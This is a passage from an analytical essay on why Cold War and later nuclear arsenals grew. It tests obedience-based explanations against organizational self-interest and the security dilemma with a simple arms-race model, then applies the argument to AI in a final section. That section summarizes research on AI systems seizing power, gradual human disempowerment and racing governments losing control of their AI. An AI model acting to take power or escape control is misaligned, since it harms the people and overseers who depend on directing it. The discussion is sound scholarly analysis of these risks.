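One explanation for the small British, French and Chinese arsenals is that their leaders had modest goals. British governments wanted to be able to destroy Moscow and some other large cities, and French leaders spoke of a weak country deterring a strong one by threatening more damage than a conquest would be worth. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. None of them tried to disarm the Soviet Union or the United States, so new enemy missiles did not automatically become targets. If modest goals kept these arsenals small, demanding goals probably explain much of the American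 and Soviet excess, as the faithful-service explanation holds.

British policy in the 1970s fits this well. When the Soviet Union put missile defenses around Moscow, Britain developed Chevaline rather than buying more submarines. Under this system, each Polaris missile carried two warheads and a set of decoys instead of three warheads. Organizations could still benefit, even though each missile carried fewer warheads. Chevaline kept the British weapons laboratory busy and cost about £1 billion, and governments did not tell Parliament about it until 1980.

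The Royal Air Force also lost its main nuclear mission to the Navy in 1969, which a service with enough slack would presumably have prevented. France had nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, as the United States did, although its long-standing force of land-based missiles numbered only 18. Interservice bargaining may help explain why a country has three kinds of weapon when one might do, but it doesn't determine whether the country has hundreds of warheads or tens of thousands.

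Governments and their advisers chose their goals knowing what they could afford, which weakens the argument from goals. In both Britain and the United States, the people who would carry out the policy helped to write it. A British official who knew that the country would have four submarines, and could count on one being at sea, had good reason to define deterrence as whatever one submarine could do. An American planner with 1,000 missiles would have been tempted to define it as something that required a large force.

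Lack of money is therefore the obvious rival explanation for the small British and French arsenals, but it does not explain why China's stayed small. If British and French officers wanted much larger forces and could not get the money, their small arsenals are weak evidence of their motives. They would suggest that American wealth let organizations expand when their European counterparts could not. China's economy, however, grew more than tenfold between 1990 and 2018, while its arsenal grew very little.

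Technical difficulty explains even less about why China built so few warheads. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, and outside analysts believe it stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons around 1990. A government that wanted more warheads and was struggling to build them would have kept making this material. Technical problems did delay China's long-range missiles and submarines, so they better explain why it had few delivery systems than why it had few warheads.

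The remaining possibility is that China's nuclear organizations were too weak to ask for more. The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in 2010 that Chinese leaders saw little military use for nuclear weapons, and that political turmoil had also kept the armed forces from developing their own nuclear strategy. China set up its missile force in 1966, as the Cultural Revolution was beginning. If weak organizations were the main reason for restraint, that supports the self-interest explanation, because it implies that a stronger missile force would have led to a larger arsenal.

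France doesn't fit that view well. Its Atomic Energy Commission was powerful enough in the 1950s to prepare for a bomb before any government had openly decided to build one, yet the arsenal stayed small. In Pakistan, a more extreme case, the army controls the nuclear weapons with little civilian supervision, and SIPRI put the stockpile at about 170 warheads in January 2025. Slack alone evidently does not produce tens of thousands of weapons, although Pakistan was too poor to build that many anyway.

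The comparison can't separate these causes completely. The two countries with enormous arsenals tried hardest to be able to destroy enemy forces, but they also had the largest military industries, allies to protect, and armies that expected to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Britain and France could rely on American protection, while China had no comparable protector after it broke with the Soviet Union around 1960. China's decades of restraint are therefore the best evidence that leaders' goals mattered.

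### China's expansion

China has since changed course. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found that it was building about 300 missile silos in three fields in its northern deserts. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. A stockpile of 1,000 would still be less than a thirtieth of the American peak.

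Chinese leaders may want more nuclear weapons than they used to. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would build a strong system of strategic deterrence. Tong Zhao, a Chinese analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that Xi and those around him see a larger arsenal as a source of political influence and expect it to make the United States treat China with more respect. If so, the missile force is expanding because political leaders told it to.

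Others emphasize fear of an American first strike. They argue that China still wants only to be able to retaliate, but that more accurate American missiles, better sensors and missile defenses have made that harder. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo needs 40 to strike 20 silos and 640 to strike 320. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles, each with one warhead, so it would have to use many of its submarine weapons as well. Some of the silos could stand empty and still absorb American warheads. This would also be faithful service, since China would need a larger force to meet the same goal. The timing weakens this explanation, because American forces had threatened China's few silos for decades before it built more.

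Organizational interest is harder to rule out than either account suggests. At the end of 2015, Xi made the missile force a full service, the Rocket Force, equal to the army, navy and air force. Work on the silo fields began within about five years. One would expect a service with new standing to ask for more. But Xi may have raised its status because he already wanted a larger arsenal.

Rocket Force officers certainly had room to pursue their own interests. In 2023 Xi replaced the force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and air force, and investigators pursued other senior officers and missile-industry executives for corruption. If the old leaders had been driving the expansion for their own benefit, removing them should have slowed the program. The Pentagon did report slower warhead production in 2024, but it also thought that China had by then loaded more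 than 100 missiles into the new silos. Without Chinese target lists or meeting minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the slowdown came from the purge, a technical problem or a schedule that Xi approved years earlier.

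## Whether perfectly obedient agents would still have raced

Removing ambitious officers slows an arms buildup only if they were driving it. A buildup can also continue because leaders want to be safe and the weapons that make them feel safe frighten the other side. If that was the main cause in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union would have raced even if every general, scientist and factory director had done exactly what the country's leaders wanted. The argument goes like this:

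1. Leaders in both countries wanted to be secure even in the worst case.
2. The weapons that made one country more secure threatened the other.
3. Agents who simply obeyed would have built those weapons.
4. So the two countries would have raced even if their agents had no slack.

The conclusion doesn't establish how large the arsenals would have been. It is equally consistent with a race that stopped at 1,000 warheads on each side and one that stopped at 30,000.

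### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the problem in the second premise the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. For example, Britain once needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

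Nobody has to be greedy for an arms race to start. Jervis uses Rousseau's example of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one suspects that another will run off after a rabbit, he has reason to chase a rabbit himself, even though they would all prefer the stag. Governments also face the problem that leaders who are content with the status quo can't bind their successors.

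According to Jervis, the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when countries can't tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Nuclear weapons partly reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When neither side can protect its people, a force that can only retaliate against cities is defensive. Shelters and missile defenses are threatening, because a country that could protect its own cities might attack without fear of retaliation. By this reasoning, even the fallout shelters in Kent's program could have worried Moscow.

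Land-based missiles can retaliate against cities or destroy enemy missiles in their silos. Jervis thought a government could want an extremely large number of them for a first strike or simply for insurance, so it was very hard to infer its intentions from its forces. Historians have the same trouble inferring a commander's motives from his requests.

Missile submarines are different because an enemy must find them before it can destroy them, and having more submarine missiles of its own doesn't help it do that. If both sides relied on submarines, each could decide how many missiles it needed without counting the other's. The second premise therefore depended partly on which weapons the two countries chose, and the American services had strong preferences about that choice.

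Jervis considered the objections that other governments might treat the number of missiles as a sign of power, and that a country with more of them might be able to fight a slow war of attrition. He answered that both dangers depended largely on what leaders believed, and that American officials could weaken those beliefs by consistently calling extra missiles a waste of money. Some officials had been doing the opposite, as when General Wheeler asked in 1964 for 200 more Minuteman missiles mainly to preserve American superiority.

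### A model of two obedient sides

An invented example shows how large arsenals could grow through obedience alone. Suppose each country needs 200 weapons for retaliation, plus *k* more for each weapon the enemy has. The value of *k* is low if a country only wants to retaliate and its weapons are hard to destroy, and high if its weapons are vulnerable or it wants to destroy the enemy's. If both countries follow this rule, each is satisfied with *x* weapons, where *x* = 200 + *kx*, or *x* = 200 / (1 − *k*).

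If *k* is 0.5, two countries that start with 200 weapons each will go to 300, then 350, then 375, and settle at 400. If *k* is 0.9, they settle at 2,000. If *k* is 1, they never settle, because each country answers every new weapon with one of its own.

So far nobody has disobeyed, lied or tried to enlarge a budget. Now suppose agents in both countries pad every request by 20 percent. The total becomes *x* = 1.2 × (200 + *kx*), or *x* = 240 / (1 − 1.2*k*).

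| *k* | Weapons per side, honest requests | Weapons per side, 20 percent padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The same padding adds 40 weapons per side when *k* is 0 and 5,000 when *k* is 0.8, because each country treats the other's padding as a real threat and then pads its own reply.

Padding and loyal service therefore multiply each other's effects, so neither has a fixed share of the blame. When *k* is 0.5, padding and mutual threat together leave each side with 600 weapons, 400 more than it needs for retaliation alone. Honest requests would have reduced that excess by 200, and removing the mutual threat but keeping the padding would have reduced it by 360. Those reductions add up to 560, which is more than the whole excess.

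Padding in one country can also increase the other's honest requests. If only one side pads and *k* is 0.5, that side has about 514 weapons and the honest side about 457, instead of 400 each. Similarly, an American officer could have asked in good faith for weapons to match Soviet ones built only to keep a factory working, although many of the surplus Soviet missiles stayed in storage.

Both countries can also end up with large arsenals when only one of them wants to be able to destroy the other's weapons. Suppose each wants at least 200 weapons. The first wants two more for every enemy weapon so that it can destroy them, while the second wants only to retaliate and needs 0.4 more for every enemy weapon to be sure of doing so. They settle at 3,000 and 1,400. If the second country moves its weapons to submarines that the first can't find, it needs only 200, and the first then needs 600.

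The example is similar to, but simpler than, a well-known model by Lewis Fry Richardson, in which the amount each side adds to its arms depends on its rival's previous increase. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* points out that states in Richardson's model react to each other automatically, without foresight. Real leaders can anticipate a rival's response and decide not to provoke it.

The actual stockpiles did not follow such a simple rule either. In 1960 the United States had nearly 13 warheads for every Soviet one, far more than it could have needed just to answer the existing Soviet warheads. Totals like these don't determine *k*, so the model can show how the causes combine but not how much each contributed.

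### Rational and suboptimal arming

Charles Glaser, the political scientist who doubted the value of damage limitation, distinguishes arms races by whether a buildup is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests (*When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, 2004). If the state's circumstances require more weapons, arming is rational, even if it might provoke a war. If they don't, the buildup is suboptimal, which means it leaves the state less secure than another policy would have. Glaser considers suboptimal races the dangerous ones because they make war unnecessarily likely. His cases range from the German navy before the First World War to the American nuclear arsenal, and he judges almost all of the buildups suboptimal.

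Even with perfectly obedient agents, the United States and the Soviet Union could have raced when they should not have, because loyal agents also carry out their leaders' mistakes. If McNamara had ordered Kent's whole damage-limiting program, obedient officers would have built it, although the Soviet Union could have canceled much of the benefit for less money. Obedience would not have corrected the neglect of fire damage either.

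Glaser's work also suggests that a race between obedient agents might have been small. According to the blog post *Variable MADness*, he believed that once both sides could retaliate, modest spending on retaliatory forces would offset very large spending on offensive ones, so the competition would not be intense. If he was right, a country that wanted only to retaliate would have a low *k* in the model. If both sides had that goal, obedient agents would have stopped well short of the actual totals, and more demanding goals, shared errors or slack would have to explain the rest.

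Brendan Green disputes the view that mutual vulnerability made further competition pointless. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion of his book *The Revolution that Failed*, his central puzzle is why the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing between 1969 and 1979 if competition was pointless. Habit or self-interest might explain this. But Green's earlier work on tracking submarines suggests that a determined country could still have gained a real advantage. If so, some of the arming that looks suboptimal was a reasonable precaution.

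Even a wasteful race may do less harm than the security dilemma seems to imply. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) points out a gap in Jervis's reasoning. An enemy's reply can cancel the security a state gained from its new weapons, but this doesn't explain why the state would end up less secure than before. For that to happen, the race must do something else, such as make each side more suspicious of the other or give both an incentive to strike first.

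### Did leaders want only security?

McNamara openly endorsed planning for a worst plausible case, so the first premise has good support on the American side. But Glaser argues that states should not assume the worst when they are uncertain, because doing so can lead them to adopt overly competitive policies. If he is right, loyal agents who followed McNamara's rule would have made the race worse.

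Some leaders wanted more than security. Hines found that the Soviet leadership sought superiority because it felt safe only when it was ahead, and Wheeler's request shows that senior American officers wanted to be ahead too. Two countries cannot both have more weapons than the other, so perfectly obedient agents pursuing that goal would have kept racing until one country ran out of money or changed its goal.

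How best to respond to a state that wants superiority depends on why it wants it. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the standard advice is to deter, from insecure ones, which more weapons might only frighten further. Soviet leaders who remembered the German invasion of 1941 may have wanted superiority out of fear, but American officials could not easily have told fear from greed by looking at Soviet missiles.

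Other critics doubt that the two countries were responding closely to each other. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the arms-race metaphor a simplistic distortion and warns that belief in an endless loop of action and reaction will keep politicians from seeing the threats they face. The Soviet plan for ICBM warheads partly supports this doubt, although Soviet leaders had made it with American forces in mind. Obedient agents would have carried out the plan whether or not the United States later showed restraint.

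### Where did the goals come from?

The third premise assumes that we can remove the agents' slack without changing the leaders' goals. This is hard because agents helped form many of those goals. The study that set Eisenhower's targeting policy closely followed SAC's earlier war plans. Leaked Air Force estimates of Soviet missiles helped create the fears that made a small Minuteman force politically awkward for Kennedy. At Yalta, Ustinov helped write a doctrine for missiles that his own industry would build.

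In an older example from Jervis, the British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways to India. The gateways kept moving farther from India, and he did not know how far west the General Staff would take them. Balfour still decided policy, and the officers could truthfully say they were helping him defend India.

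Jervis also thought that pressure from a military-industrial complex would make it especially hard for two countries to cooperate, even if both were content with the status quo. On this view, organizational self-interest and the security dilemma partly overlap as explanations. A service that exaggerates a threat makes its leaders feel less secure, and loyal colleagues then work to meet what seems a greater need.

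But leaders had fears of their own. Truman took the Soviet threat seriously, and Grechko was determined not to repeat the mistakes of 1941. More candid advice would probably have eased some of these fears without removing them.

### Obedience, advice and honesty

The answer depends largely on what "perfectly obedient" means. An officer asked how many missiles it would take to destroy a list of targets can obey by giving the number, but a faithful adviser would also mention that the enemy might respond by building more targets.

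In 1903 a British general wrote a memorandum on building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to Jervis, the general compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and he recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. The general may have been entirely loyal, but his government could not have learned from the memorandum that mutual restraint was worth exploring.

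Kent gave McNamara the kind of warning that was missing from the railway memorandum, but warnings did not always stop a weapons program. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi proposed an international pledge against the hydrogen bomb, and Truman went ahead with the weapon. Jervis attributes the disagreement to different views of safety margins. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead and could therefore wait, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A president who shared the supporters' fear could hear honest advice against the program and still order it.

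Honest reporting might also have made restraint easier, though the missile gap shows that it could do little by itself. Even the CIA's forecasts were far too high, and the Soviet government kept the true number of its missiles secret. Perfectly obedient Soviet officers would have helped keep that secret and supported Khrushchev's bluff.

For the same reason, officers who are candid with their own leaders do not necessarily make verification easier. They will show inspectors only what their leaders tell them to show. Obedience could help more after the leaders had signed a treaty, because each government would have less reason to fear that the other's services would cheat without orders. Each would still have to worry about what the other's current or future leaders might order.

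Full information might not have ended the competition either. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), the cost of deterrence drives the competition, even without uncertainty about whether a rival wants more territory. Paying for arms to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the country that buys them. That country then has less to lose from fighting, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. Another model, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, suggests that military spending can stay low if defense has a strong advantage, because attacking is then difficult and a few weapons are enough to deter it.

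Finally, American and Soviet officers served different countries, and no principal stood above both. Loyal officers on each side could do their jobs perfectly and together produce a result that neither leader had wanted. Closer supervision inside each country could not correct this, because the leaders had to reach an agreement with each other or choose restraint on their own.

The review of the American target list partly tests the whole argument. After the first round of cuts, which didn't change the official goals, the list still required thousands of weapons. Obedient planners would therefore probably have wanted thousands to use against the Soviet forces that existed by then. The review doesn't show how many they would have needed if agents in both countries had been obedient since the 1950s, because there might then have been fewer Soviet weapons to target.

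### The same reasoning about AI

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a similar argument about AI. They call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system is close to a perfectly obedient agent. They argue that alignment could reduce the danger of AI systems taking power for themselves but increase the danger of people using AI to take power, since nobody can carry out such a plan with a system that won't follow orders.

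In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, people could gradually lose influence, even if each system successfully pursues the goals it was given. Competition would encourage this, because countries that kept people in charge of defense or economic planning might fall behind those that relied more on AI.

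Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in removing slack. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own people. AI systems under firm control would not challenge a leader out of personal conviction, which could make them attractive to governments. The nuclear record only weakly supports the idea that refusal restrains leaders. The United States built the hydrogen bomb even though a few physicists stayed away from the project on moral grounds.

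One reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would notice their loss of influence and use governments, markets or public opinion to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same incentives would affect all of these at once, and that a government strong enough to protect people from an AI-run economy might become harder for those people to control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are somewhat more hopeful about misuse. They think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid increasing the risk of misuse, and they particularly emphasize good governance.

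Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the security dilemma to the United States and China. They expect governments to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Governments that do not try to accumulate power may lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. But much of their paper is about the danger that countries in a hurry will neglect safety and lose control of their AI. Losing control would be a failure of obedience, so the argument about perfectly obedient agents doesn't apply.

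There are good replies to the comparison with an arms race. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI could help countries monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. Cold War leaders had no reliable way to bind their successors, so such commitments would remove one cause of the security dilemma. They also cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against AI far more capable than people. If he is right, falling behind would be less dangerous than many governments fear, and they would have less reason to match every advance.

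Leopold Aschenbrenner defended racing in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead, and that China would not start a war to keep it from taking the lead.

China may not be racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say its public statements and conduct do not clearly suggest that it is, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race. Some of those people probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from competition.
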